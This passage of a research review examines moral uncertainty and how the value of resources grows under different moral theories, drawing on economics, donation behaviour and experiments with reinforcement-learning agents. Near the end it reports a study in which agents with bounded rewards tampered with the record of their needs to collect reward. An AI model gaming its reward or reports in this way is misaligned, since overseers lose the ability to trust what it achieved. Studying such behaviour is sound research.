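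A satiable value can be especially vulnerable to threats, because it may limit how good things can get without similarly limiting how bad they can get. Suppose that on hypothesis B, every unit spent on deliberate harm lowers utility by 1. If someone carries out a threat using 1% of the budget, the harm cancels all of the 0.985 utility that B gained from its 4.2 units. Forethought concludes that preventing such threats is worth a great deal, even if it takes substantial resources, and that a small share of resources should go to the views that are easy to satisfy.

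## How moral theories value more resources

Setting aside a small share of resources for values that are easy to satisfy makes sense only if some credible moral theories are easy to satisfy. How easy a theory is to satisfy depends partly on whether the resources make a fixed number of people better off or support more people. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen assumed that extra resources for a fixed population have diminishing value, whereas doubling the population might double the value. MacAskill agreed, given today's technology, but suggested that if people could extend their lives indefinitely, and welfare were proportional to happy years lived, returns might not diminish even for a fixed population.

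### Theories that add up lives

Suppose a person with r units of resources has welfare √r − 1, so a life with less than one unit is not worth living. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare. Prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, for example by adding up the square roots of welfare.

| Resources | Total welfare of 25 people | Prioritarian value of 25 people | Total welfare with the best number of people |
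|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 400 | 75 | 43 | 100 |
| 1,600 | 175 | 66 | 400 |
| 6,400 | 375 | 97 | 1,600 |

Both theories are concave when the population is fixed, and prioritarianism is more sharply so. The last column is linear, for a reason that applies to many theories. Suppose each life with r units contributes h(r) to a theory's total. R units of resources can support R/r such lives, so the value is

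R × h(r)/r

The best r maximizes h(r)/r and doesn't depend on R. An agent with twice the resources should therefore create twice as many lives of the same kind, which doubles the value. So a theory that adds up separate contributions from lives is linear in resources when resources can create lives, however sharply h curves.

For total utilitarianism, the best lives in this model have 4 units of resources each and a welfare of 1. Critical-level views count only the welfare above some level. If that level is 1, the best lives have 16 units and a welfare of 3, and value still grows linearly with resources, but half as fast. If a prioritarian applies the square-root formula to new lives, the best ones have about 1.8 units and a welfare of 1/3, so the prioritarian would create more than twice as many people as the total utilitarian.

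Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that adding a concern for priority, equality or perfection to utilitarianism doesn't automatically bound value. For example, a theory might multiply total welfare by a factor that measures how equal the distribution is. Adding a second copy of the same population leaves that factor unchanged and doubles the value. But a theory that valued *only* equality would be satiable. If one person has 10 units and another has 30, giving the first person 20 more makes them equal, and any further units, shared evenly, add nothing.

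### Averages and variable values

Average utilitarianism divides total welfare by the number of people, so for a fixed population, value varies with resources in the same way as on the total view. Creating people raises the average only if their welfare is above it. One participant in Tremlett's symposium therefore gave average utilitarianism as an example of a theory that isn't linear in resources. MacAskill replied that it is roughly linear in resources as long as one possible being's welfare is too. An average utilitarian could give all resources to this being, whom MacAskill calls Mr Utility Monster, and the value would equal total welfare divided by the number of people who have ever lived.

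The reply works only if some being's welfare never levels off. If the being's welfare were √r − 1, a hundred times the resources would produce only about ten times the welfare. The average view can also become linear without such a being. Suppose a trillion people live in distant galaxies with an average welfare of 2. Adding n people with a welfare of 3 raises the average by n/(10¹² + n), which is nearly proportional to n until n reaches many billions. When the population elsewhere is large enough, average utilitarianism behaves like a critical-level view whose critical level is that population's average welfare.

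Variable-value views, which Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng developed in the 1980s, lie between the total and average views. An extra good life adds a lot of value when few people exist and less as the population grows. One version multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that levels off, such as 1 − e^(−N/S), where N is the number of people and S is a constant. If S is 10 billion and a person with r resources has welfare √r − 1, the best population never exceeds about 12.6 billion, however large the budget. A very rich agent should then spend almost everything on making those people better off, so value grows only as the square root of resources.

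### Person-affecting views

Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in the symposium, summarized his person-affecting view with the slogan "Make people happy, not make happy people". On this view, creating happy people adds no value, which leaves only the concave value of benefiting people who will exist anyway. His version is asymmetric, so creating miserable people is still bad, and the value of preventing miserable lives grows with their number.

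Such a view can still place great value on more resources. St Jules expects that humanity's descendants could be astronomically numerous if it survives, and he thinks improving their lives matters more than preventing extinction. MacAskill objected that nearly everything we do changes who will exist, so we aren't benefiting those particular people. St Jules answered that, on wider versions of the view, it is better if a person with a better life exists instead of someone with a worse one.

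Mogensen used four outcomes, which he credited to Teruji Thomas, to argue against the whole family. Each number is a person's welfare, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B seems better than A, because it has two good lives in place of a bad one. B and C have the same number of people at the same levels, so they are equally good. C and D contain the same people, and D is at least as good by total welfare. (Mogensen says that D's total is higher, but both totals are 9. The argument only needs D's total to be no lower.) So D must be better than A. But D only adds a happy person to A, which is no improvement on the person-affecting view.

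A prioritarian can resist the argument by preferring C to D, but replacing the 6 with a large enough number would restore it. St Jules would let the ranking of two outcomes depend on which other options are available. Mogensen doubted that this helps, because outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them. The argument gives an agent reason to lower its credence in one of the main theories on which extra people add no value.

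### Lists of goods and ideals of perfection

Objective-list theories hold that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. Perfectionist theories value excellence and achievement. Under either kind of theory, value can grow with resources in almost any way, depending on what the theory counts. If every friendship counts separately, a world with twice as many similar lives has twice the value, but if what matters is that someone proves a theorem, a second proof on another planet adds little. One participant in the symposium suggested that nearly identical lives might also add less than varied ones, so a limited number of people could provide most of the possible value.

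Tyler John, another participant, pointed to theories in which value is *superlinear*, or convex, in resources because a well-arranged whole is worth more than the sum of its parts. The earlier model of value as a product of factors is an example if all the factors rise with resources.

### Easygoing and fussy views

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* instead classifies moral views by how hard it is to achieve most of the value that humanity could achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. They assign a value of 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great". A view is *fussy* if, by its standards, such futures are very unlikely (say, below 1%) given that humanity survives and tries no harder than it does today to bring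 about the best outcomes. Otherwise it is more or less *easygoing*.

One test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people in our solar system, with no war and hardly any suffering. The question is which kinds of moral view would rate this future as mostly great.

**Unbounded views.** Moorhouse and MacAskill set superlinear views aside as very implausible. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a collection that includes the essay, explains that such views imply that a high risk of extinction is worth taking for a chance of settling space slightly faster. Moorhouse and MacAskill also set aside concave views without a ceiling, which they think share most of the problems of both linear and bounded views. For hedging, though, these concave views can differ greatly from linear ones. If g galaxies have a utility of ln(1 + g), about 141,000 galaxies provide half the value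 of 20 billion.

About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even controlling nearly all of the galaxies would not be enough, because the value also depends on how their resources are used. A linear view values each parcel of resources separately, so the best future repeats the single most efficient arrangement as often as possible. This might be a planet that lasts for ages, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that few arrangements produce even half as much value per unit of resources as the best one. They cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about minds very different from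 ours, but they add that if we are merely unsure whether a few uses are vastly better than the rest, a few uses will still be vastly better in expectation.

Some moral theories put a ceiling on the total value of the universe. If the universe is very large and other civilizations are common, humanity can change that total only slightly, so value is nearly linear in humanity's resources, as it is for a small donor. Suppose the ceiling has the exponential form used earlier, and everything humanity could do amounts to a millionth of the scale s. The last galaxy is then worth 99.9999% as much as the first, so the view is fussy in the same way as a linear one.

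Beckstead and Thomas observe that if value has an upper limit and enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the universe may already be close to that limit. Greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty would then have only trivial value.

Some moral theories put a ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes. Rankings under such a theory don't depend on what happens elsewhere, but they can place an option below another that gives the universe a worse chance of reaching some levels of value and no better chance of reaching any. Suppose distant galaxies contain either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. One option adds 10 units in either case, for a total of 10 or 20. Another adds 21 units in the first case and 1 in the second, for a total of 21 or 11. The second option is better for the universe, since its lower total is 11 rather than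 10 and its higher total is 21 rather than 20. But if the value of adding x units is 1 − e^(−x/5), the first option has an expected value of 0.86 and the second 0.58.

The ceiling on value must also be low enough for humanity to approach it. Mogensen pointed out that value could level off and still leave room for futures many orders of magnitude better than the default. MacAskill replied that people believe in a ceiling because of common-sense intuitions, which suggest that a common-sense utopia would already be more than halfway to the ceiling.

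### Counting goods and bads

A view with a low ceiling on value also needs a rule for combining good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as lives of suffering. If v is the bounded function, g the amount of good and b the amount of bad, the rule can apply v to each amount *separately* and add the results, v(g) + v(−b), or apply v to them *jointly* by taking the difference first, v(g − b).

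Forethought compares producing 10 units of good and 1 of bad with producing 5 units of good and nothing bad. If v(x) is 1 − e^(−x/2) for gains and the mirror image for losses, the results are:

| Outcome | Separately | Jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Counting goods and bads separately makes a view extremely sensitive to bads. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star achieves at least half the maximum possible value, and the view treats goods and bads symmetrically. If a civilization fills all 10²² reachable stars and uses one star's worth of resources badly, it loses at least half of that maximum. For comparison, the same fraction of the world's $400 trillion in wealth is about four millionths of a cent. If bads weigh more than goods, or have no lower limit, an even smaller share of resources used badly would lose as much value.

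Views that count goods and bads jointly are easygoing, since a large surplus of good can outweigh a great deal of bad. But Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a small addition can then make too much difference. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out some larger number of flourishing galaxies. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, these views may also favor extinction over a small risk of something terrible.

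Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. Their argument leaves out some views, including those on which some outcomes cannot be compared. It also doesn't fit views about averages very well, because one bad star in 10²² would hardly lower an average. St Jules considers average utilitarianism implausible because adding lives of slightly milder torture would count as an improvement if the average life were torture.

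A fussy view may also be easy to compromise with. On a view that counts goods separately, the resources of only a few stars are enough to achieve nearly all the possible good. Supporters of a rival view can use the rest, as long as they create nothing that the first view counts as bad. If they create even a tiny amount of something it counts as bad, the two views are directly opposed and the compromise fails.

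### Infinite gambles and the price of a ceiling

Linear views are accused of *fanaticism* because they rank a tiny chance of an enormous future above the certainty of a wonderful one. MacAskill finds such rankings problematic even when the chance is larger, such as ranking a 10% chance of a common-sense utopia 20 times the size, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. He also finds views with diminishing value "really problematic" and isn't excited about any view.

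Mogensen mentioned a more formal argument for a ceiling. If we extend the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, utility must be bounded. If it weren't, then for every n there would be an outcome with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. A gamble that yields the nth outcome with probability 1/2ⁿ would have infinite expected utility, because each outcome adds at least 1. Continuity requires that some mixture of this gamble and a bad outcome be exactly as good as an ordinary good outcome. But no mixture could be, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the gamble would be better than any single outcome. A ceiling on utility avoids the problem because it also limits how much any gamble can be worth.

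Some gambles have no expected value. In the Pasadena game, the possible payoffs contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value, and these terms can sum to any number, depending on the order in which one adds them. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the real future may be a gamble of this kind. In his model, civilization spreads into isolated clusters that multiply or die out independently, and each year of a cluster's existence may be good or bad on average. Very long futures are so probable in this model that the expected total value is undefined. An agent that adds up value impartially and relies on expected value alone then can't rank any of its options. Wilkinson thinks a stronger extension of expected value theory can rank them without a ceiling on value or risk aversion. If he is right, such gambles give an agent a reason to refine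 its decision rule, but not necessarily to reject linear views.

A ceiling on utility also has a drawback, because it can make an agent refuse an enormous gain to avoid a slightly higher risk. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a devil who offers to exchange one certain year of happy life for 10 years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on for 50,000 offers. An agent with linear utility accepts them all and is left with less than one chance in 10²¹ of living at all. An agent whose utility is 1 − e^(−x/100) for x years accepts three offers and refuses the fourth. It prefers a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years to a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years, or even of a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory must be reckless like the first agent, be timid like the second, or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

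### Shapes at three scales

The following table assumes, except where it says otherwise, that each person's welfare has diminishing returns.

| Theory | More resources for the same people | Resources that create more good lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Concave | Linear |
| Critical-level views | Concave | Linear, for lives above the critical level |
| Average utilitarianism | Concave, or linear if one being can gain without limit | No gain unless the new lives are above average |
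| Variable-value views | Concave | Concave, with a ceiling |
| Prioritarianism | More sharply concave | Linear |
| Equality alone | Satiable | No gain |
| Total welfare adjusted for equality | Concave | Linear |
| Person-affecting views | Concave | No gain |
| Objective-list and perfectionist views | Usually concave | Linear, bounded or convex, depending on what they count |

These differences rarely justify splitting a personal donation, because it is too small for returns to diminish much under any of the theories. A national budget is large enough for returns to diminish, and most of it goes to people who will exist anyway. Nearly every theory in the table values such spending concavely, so a government that is unsure which theory is right will usually have reason to fund several programs. Policies that change the size of the population, such as child subsidies, are an exception, because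 total utilitarianism values them linearly and person-affecting views may not value them at all.

At a cosmic scale, the additive theories are linear, and the choice between a linear and a bounded view depends heavily on how the agent scales them. Forethought considers an agent with equal credence in one unbounded view and two bounded ones. If all three views value extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded view. Its average value is 0.53, so the agent should prefer it to an even chance of the best future or extinction, which is worth 0.5. But around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. An agent using this scale would have had to cut the weight of each happy life on the unbounded view by the same factor. Moorhouse and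 MacAskill find this absurd and think the more plausible scales give the unbounded view more influence over choices between good futures.

Two linear theories can still produce a compromise if they differ on how to use resources. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in total utilitarianism and 0.4 in a critical-level view with a critical level of 1, and a life with r units of resources has welfare √r − 1. Total utilitarianism favors lives with 4 units, and the critical-level view favors lives with 16. The credence-weighted value of a life is √r − 1.4, so lives with 7.84 units produce the most expected value from a fixed budget. Spending the whole budget on them achieves 92% of the possible value on total utilitarianism and 82% on the critical-level view. Any split of the galaxies between 4-unit and 16-unit lives would have a lower expected value.

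## What people's choices show about the shape of their values

Moral theories disagree about how value grows with resources, but people's behavior also provides evidence. Economists have measured this most precisely, because governments weighing the costs and benefits of a policy need to know how much less a dollar is worth to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists estimate the *elasticity of marginal utility*, the percentage by which the value of another dollar falls when income rises by 1%. This is the curvature g of the power family, so any estimate of it implies a division of the two-project budget.

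### Measuring the value of another dollar

One method is to ask people how happy they are. In *The Marginal Utility of Income*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) used six surveys with about 212,000 responses from over 50 countries. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 10, adjusted for age, education, marital status and employment, and fitted a curve linking income to happiness. The best-fitting value of g, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises, was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. Estimates from the individual surveys ranged from 1.19 to 1.34. At 1.26, an extra dollar is worth about 18 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income.

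People may not use a happiness scale evenly, though. When experimenters asked people to rate the length of noises from 1 to 7, the ratings rose more and more slowly as the noises got longer, but ratings on a scale with no upper limit were roughly proportional to length. If people also squeeze their happiness ratings together near the top of the scale, utility will look more curved than it is. Layard and colleagues found signs of this, but correcting for it lowered their estimate of the curvature only to 1.24. They still had to assume that income adds to happiness separately from everything else. Without an assumption like this, we can't tell from the data how much of the curvature comes from utility and how much from the way people use the scale.

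Matthew Killingsworth (2021) instead used a phone app to ask some 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments. Their well-being rose roughly with the logarithm of income, even at high incomes, which corresponds to a g of 1. In a later analysis with Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers, the well-being of the least happy people stopped rising at around $100,000 a year. An average curve can therefore hide a minority for whom more money stops helping fairly early, either because it has met their needs or because it can't fix their remaining troubles.

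Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, mostly inferred g from what people do rather than how they feel:

| Evidence | What implies a higher g | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax rates | Rates that rise steeply with income, if tax costs everyone equal utility | 1.52 | 0.05 |
| Income tax rates since 1948 | The same | 1.57 | 0.48 |
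| Consumption and interest rates | Spending plans that respond little to interest rates | 1.58 | 0.21 |
| Demand for food | Demand that responds strongly to income and weakly to price | 3.57 | 2.19 |
| Insurance | Buying a lot of cover even when it is expensive | 2.19 | 0.24 |
| Life satisfaction (from Layard and colleagues) | Happiness that levels off as income rises | 1.32 | 0.17 |

If g is 1, losing a fifth of their income reduces a rich person's utility by the same amount as a poor person's, so a flat tax would impose equal sacrifice. Britain taxes higher incomes at higher rates, so if its governments were aiming at equal sacrifice, the tax method implies that g is above 1.

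Groom and Maddison average these estimates in two ways, getting 1.53 and 1.59, and recommend 1.5. The first average weights each estimate by its precision, which gives the estimate from the current tax schedule about 85% of the weight. That schedule reveals voters' values only if it was meant to impose equal sacrifice, but leaving that estimate out raises the average only to 1.60. A more serious problem is that the insurance and life-satisfaction estimates differ by almost three standard errors. A test doesn't reject a single value for all the methods, but the result is close (p = 0.076).

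Experts who choose the number by judgment tend to set it slightly lower. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed academics who had published on how governments should value future costs and benefits. Among the 173 who gave a figure for g, the mean was 1.35 and the median was 1, with answers from 0 to 5. The answers may vary partly because g can stand for a dislike of inequality, of uneven consumption over time or of risk. They are also advice to governments, so they may reflect what the experts think is fair as well as how fast people's enjoyment levels off.

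Estimates of risk aversion vary even more. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and found that publication bias had made the published figures too high on average. After correcting for this, they put the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The finance figures are probably higher because many of them include a dislike of gambling or some peculiarity of financial markets, not because the people studied get so much less from an extra dollar. Hammitt (2026) argues that every approach to estimating the marginal utility of income needs strong assumptions, which people don't always recognize, and that choosing a number is a matter of judgment.

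### What the estimates imply for a budget

If the utilities of projects A and B have the same curvature, the rule from the power family turns each estimate into a percentage split between the two projects.

| Estimate | g | Credences 0.6 and 0.4 | Credences 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drupp and colleagues, median | 1 | 60 / 40 | 90 / 10 |
| Layard and colleagues | 1.26 | 58 / 42 | 85 / 15 |
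| Groom and Maddison, recommended value | 1.5 | 57 / 43 | 81 / 19 |
| Groom and Maddison, insurance | 2.19 | 55 / 45 | 73 / 27 |
| Elminejad and colleagues, top of the finance range | 7 | 51 / 49 | 58 / 42 |

At credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the disagreement among economists hardly matters. Someone whose values had this shape would hedge heavily just by maximizing V.

But the estimates describe a person's whole income, and a gift usually comes on top of an income. Suppose a woman wants to help either her brother or an old friend, and is unsure whether family or friendship creates a duty to help, with a credence of 0.6 in family. Each of them already has 100 units, and g is 1.5. She should give everything to her brother unless she has more than about 31 units to give. With 100 units, she should give him 70 and her friend 30, because the 57/43 split applies to what each has after the gift.

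The connection is weaker still for a charity, because it can move on to new recipients. If it doubles the income of one poor household after another, at the same cost each time, the thousandth household gains as much as the first. Value is then linear in the charity's budget until the charity runs out of equally poor households, however sharply each household's utility curves. Measurements of how people value their own consumption therefore don't give the curvature of a moral view that adds up benefits to many people, and they are even less informative about the value of wilderness or knowledge.

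The estimates also come from a fairly narrow range of incomes. A proposal published by the research organization Equitable Growth (2025) would use g to weight gains and losses in policy analysis. It limits the weights to between 5, for household incomes of about $14,000, and 0.2, for those of about $140,000, which implies a g of about 1.4. According to the proposal, academics know little about the marginal utility of income outside this range, which includes about 85% of American households.

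This gap matters most for whether values are satiable. A power function has no ceiling when g is 1, but it has one whenever g is above 1. Multiplying someone's income by ten takes them 68% of the way from their present utility to the ceiling if g is 1.5, and 45% if g is 1.26. Estimates of g can therefore imply almost the same split of an ordinary budget but different answers about whether a person could ever have nearly enough. Comparing incomes that differ by a factor of ten can't establish what happens when resources grow a millionfold.

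### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Surveys about nature come closer to measuring what people value for its own sake. In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay for a measure to keep migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. They told one group it would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Researchers call this pattern *scope insensitivity*.

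Taken literally, the answers imply that the value of saving birds is extremely satiable, since saving 1% of them would achieve 91% of the value of saving them all. Diminishing returns to the respondents' own money can't explain this. Someone with an income of $50,000 and a g of 1.5 who values every bird equally and would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds should be willing to pay about $7,100 to save 200,000.

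Perhaps people care mainly that someone is dealing with the problem, and much less about how many birds this saves. A person can coherently want there to be *some* wild birds on the ponds, just as they can want only one copy of a book. Or perhaps respondents barely noticed the number. Respondents in all three groups may have pictured the same single bird soaked in oil and named a sum that matched their feeling about it.

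Critics of the survey offered a third explanation. Michael Hanemann pointed out that respondents also read that the birds at stake were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population. Someone who cared about the population's survival could reasonably treat these fractions as much the same. In a 1997 review, Richard Carson argued that poor survey design explained many such results and that in most tests people were willing to pay more for a larger quantity. But the amount they will pay usually rises by a far smaller proportion than the quantity.

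People also tend to respond more to quantity when they see the different amounts side by side. This favors the view that they had failed to register the number, because a satiable value would stay flat even in a direct comparison. This evidence isn't decisive, because people who see both numbers may raise the second answer just to look consistent. A better test would offer people a choice between saving 2,000 birds for certain and a 2% chance of saving 200,000. The gamble saves 4,000 on average, so anyone who values every bird equally and has no special dislike of gambling should take it. Someone whose value is nearly satisfied by the first 2,000 should refuse it.

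The difference matters to an agent that hopes to satisfy a hypothesis with few resources. Suppose hypothesis B concerns birds, 100 units would save 200,000 of them, and hypothesis A is linear. An agent that trusts the survey might give project B a single unit and believe it has secured 91% of the value under hypothesis B. If birds actually count equally, it has secured 1%. The expected value is then 0.598 instead of 0.6, which is a small loss, but the agent has hardly hedged.

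### Spreading money around

Many people divide money without a clear view about returns. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler (2001) first studied savers who divide their money evenly among the funds on offer. Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang later found that people with retirement accounts tended to divide money evenly among the funds they *chose*, but that the range on offer had less influence on how much went into stocks.

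A donor who splits her money equally among the charities on a website would give 75% to animals if it listed three animal charities and one poverty charity, but 25% if it listed one animal charity and three poverty charities. Her credences would be the same in both cases, so the split is unlikely to express her uncertainty about values.

*Probability matching* is a closer parallel to the proportional split. In the standard experiment, people repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on next. If one light comes on 60% of the time at random, someone who always guesses that light will be right 60% of the time. Many people instead guess it on about 60% of the rounds, and are right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). In the two-project budget, 0.6 and 0.52 are also the values of V for the corner choice and the proportional split when both hypotheses are linear. Lloyd cites a 1991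 experiment by Graham Loomes in which many people divided resources in a similar way when they were uncertain about facts.

Lloyd doesn't think that rules for uncertainty about facts must carry over to values. The guessing game has an agreed score, the number of correct guesses, and probability matching does worse by it, but Lloyd disputes that V is the right score for a choice between moral theories. Probability matching therefore doesn't refute the proportional split, though it makes the split's intuitive appeal weaker evidence for it, because people feel the same pull in the guessing game, where matching clearly lowers their score.

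Snowden's case against splitting small donations has the same target. Plant thinks such donors are mostly responding to moral uncertainty. That may be true of those who have thought about it, but people also split gifts when the options don't differ on any moral question. Jonathan Baron and Ewa Szymanska's *Heuristics and Biases in Charity* (2011) describes people who give part of a donation to a less efficient charity even when they know another would do more with the money. Uncertainty about values can't easily explain a split between two charities that do the same kind of good. Some donors may split their gifts to get the feeling of having helped several times, and others may not believe the efficiency figures.

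### Dividing a fortune between worldviews

Coefficient Giving is the best-known large funder to divide its budget deliberately. It published its reasons in 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy. They included diminishing returns and the lack of a common scale. It also wanted to build up staff and knowledge in several fields in case its views changed, and to be useful to donors with different values. Finally, it imagined the worldviews as people who don't yet know how much influence each will have, and who might agree in advance to share resources. Only this last reason resembles the bargaining rules. Preparing for a change of views would justify some spending on several causes even for a funder that maximized V and had linear hypotheses, because what it learned could improve its later choices.

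Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the organization's main funders, as people who have promised to give away billions, apparently in line with the proportional split. The word "apparently" is needed because the shares Holden Karnofsky described in a 2018 update, when he ran the organization, depended only partly on how plausible each worldview was. They also depended on practical considerations and on whether a worldview had unusually good opportunities. Since taking its present name in November 2025, the organization has put more effort into working with other donors. If those donors bring money for particular causes, its total spending will be weaker evidence of the weight it gives each worldview.

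Even a donor with complete records and no outside partners would be hard to interpret. Suppose she gives 60 units to project A and 40 to project B. Each of the following would explain it:

| How the donor decides | Her credence in hypothesis A |
|---|---|
| Maximizes V with square-root utility | 0.55 |
| Maximizes V with logarithmic utility | 0.60 |
| Maximizes V with a g of 1.5 | 0.65 |
| Maximizes V with a g of 2 | 0.69 |
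| Splits in proportion to credence, with linear utility | 0.60 |
| Uses the Nash rule, with linear utility and disagreement utilities of 0 | 0.60 |
| Gives equally to five charities, three of which serve hypothesis A | Any |

Asking the donor for her credence in hypothesis A would rule out some of these explanations, but not all. If it is 0.6, one could tell her that everything at stake under hypothesis B matters twice as much as she had thought. With logarithmic utility, a donor who maximizes V would move from 60/40 to 43/57, while one who splits by credence or uses the Nash rule would stay at 60/40. Removing one of the charities that serve hypothesis A would identify a donor who gives equally to everything on the list, because she would cut project A's share to half.

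## Experiments with artificial agents uncertain about their reward

When a donor splits their giving, it is hard to tell why, because several decision rules can produce the same split. Researchers who build an artificial agent write down its value hypotheses, credences and decision rule, so they can see where a compromise comes from.

### Rewards that add up over time

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, the *reward*, after each step and learns a policy that maximizes the expected total. Later rewards usually count for slightly less. Let d(s) be the expected number of steps the agent spends in state s, discounted in the same way, and let r(s) be the reward there. The expected total is then the sum of d(s) × r(s) over all states. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* points out that this sum is a linear function of the d(s). A designer who gives a household robot one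 point for every minute it walks the dog therefore makes the tenth hour count about as much as the first, whether or not she values them equally.

Averaging several candidate rewards keeps the objective linear. If the robot has credence pᵢ in reward function rᵢ, its expected total is the sum over all states of

d(s) × (p₁r₁(s) + … + pₙrₙ(s))

The part in parentheses is itself a reward function, so the robot acts exactly as if it were certain of the average. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) adds that an objective of this kind always has a best policy without randomizing. Armstrong's robot, which goes to one square and stays there, follows such a policy.

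Assuming that an agent adds up rewards is stronger than assuming it has a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions give an agent a utility for each whole history, and one could define the reward for a step as the change in that utility. But *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that this reward may depend on everything that happened before, and that a reward based only on the latest experience requires a further axiom. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a weaker axiom would let each step scale later rewards as well as add to the total. A designer who wants diminishing returns can also keep adding up rewards if the state records how long the dog has already walked.

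Another approach is to maximize a concave function of the time spent in each state. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and square-root utility, an agent would spend 69% of its time on the first hypothesis's square, the same share as in the two-project budget. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) explains that this is harder to learn because the agent generally has to estimate how often its policy visits every combination of state and action, and a large environment has very many combinations.

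### Concave and bounded rewards in training

A learning method may lead an agent to a corner choice even when the objective is concave. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) trained a language model to answer survey questions as a randomly selected adult from a given country would. If 60% of the country's adults choose the first of two answers, the model should choose it 60% of the time. The training objective was the squared length of the target distribution minus the squared error. In this example, matching the target scores 0.52 and always giving the more popular answer scores 0.20.

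GRPO, a common training method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question, still collapsed onto the most popular answer. A modified version, Team-GRPO, reached the target distribution. The paper also calculated where each method would end up in 18 settings with rewards for groups of answers. GRPO never did better than REINFORCE, an older method used here without comparing answers, and REINFORCE never did better than Team-GRPO. The model in this experiment was not uncertain about its values, but the result means that if an agent with such uncertainty makes a corner choice, its designer can't conclude that the reward was linear.

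A bounded reward removes the incentive to accumulate resources without limit, but tampering may still be the easiest way to satisfy it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave agents in two simple grid worlds a reward for reducing three needs. An agent whose total need fell from 10 to 2 would receive 8 however it got there, so it would gain nothing by repeatedly getting hungry and eating. But the agents could also tamper with the record of their needs, and they did so in both tasks.

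### Robots that plan for the worst reward

Older experiments, from 2017 onward, tested agents that were unsure which of several reward functions was right. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot whose designer wrote a reward for dirt, grass and a target, but forgot that the robot might encounter lava. The robot treated the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. The training world had no lava, so reward functions that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior there as ones that didn't, and the robot treated both as plausible.

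At each step, the robot assumed whichever sampled reward function was worst for that step. If it had maximized the expected reward instead, it would have used only the average and ignored the rest of this uncertainty. In test worlds with 5% lava, the robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. All the methods did worse when a classifier that had never seen lava first sorted the terrain into familiar types.

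The robot was cautious because it followed a rule averse to risk across hypotheses, but this rule can also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Suppose crossing some new terrain is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, while going around is worth 0. Crossing has an expected value of 8.9, but a robot that judges each option by its worst case goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason, and suggest that it ask the designer questions instead.

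The worst-case rule also depends on an arbitrary reference point. If we measure every reward relative to crossing, then crossing scores 0 on every hypothesis and going around scores −10 at worst, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results with the average experience from training. This average is a sensible choice when the test world resembles the training world, but the robot's behavior still depends on the reference point, much as the Nash rule's compromise depends on the disagreement point.

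Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, used a less extreme rule. Their agent maximizes

λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × (average return over the worst cases)

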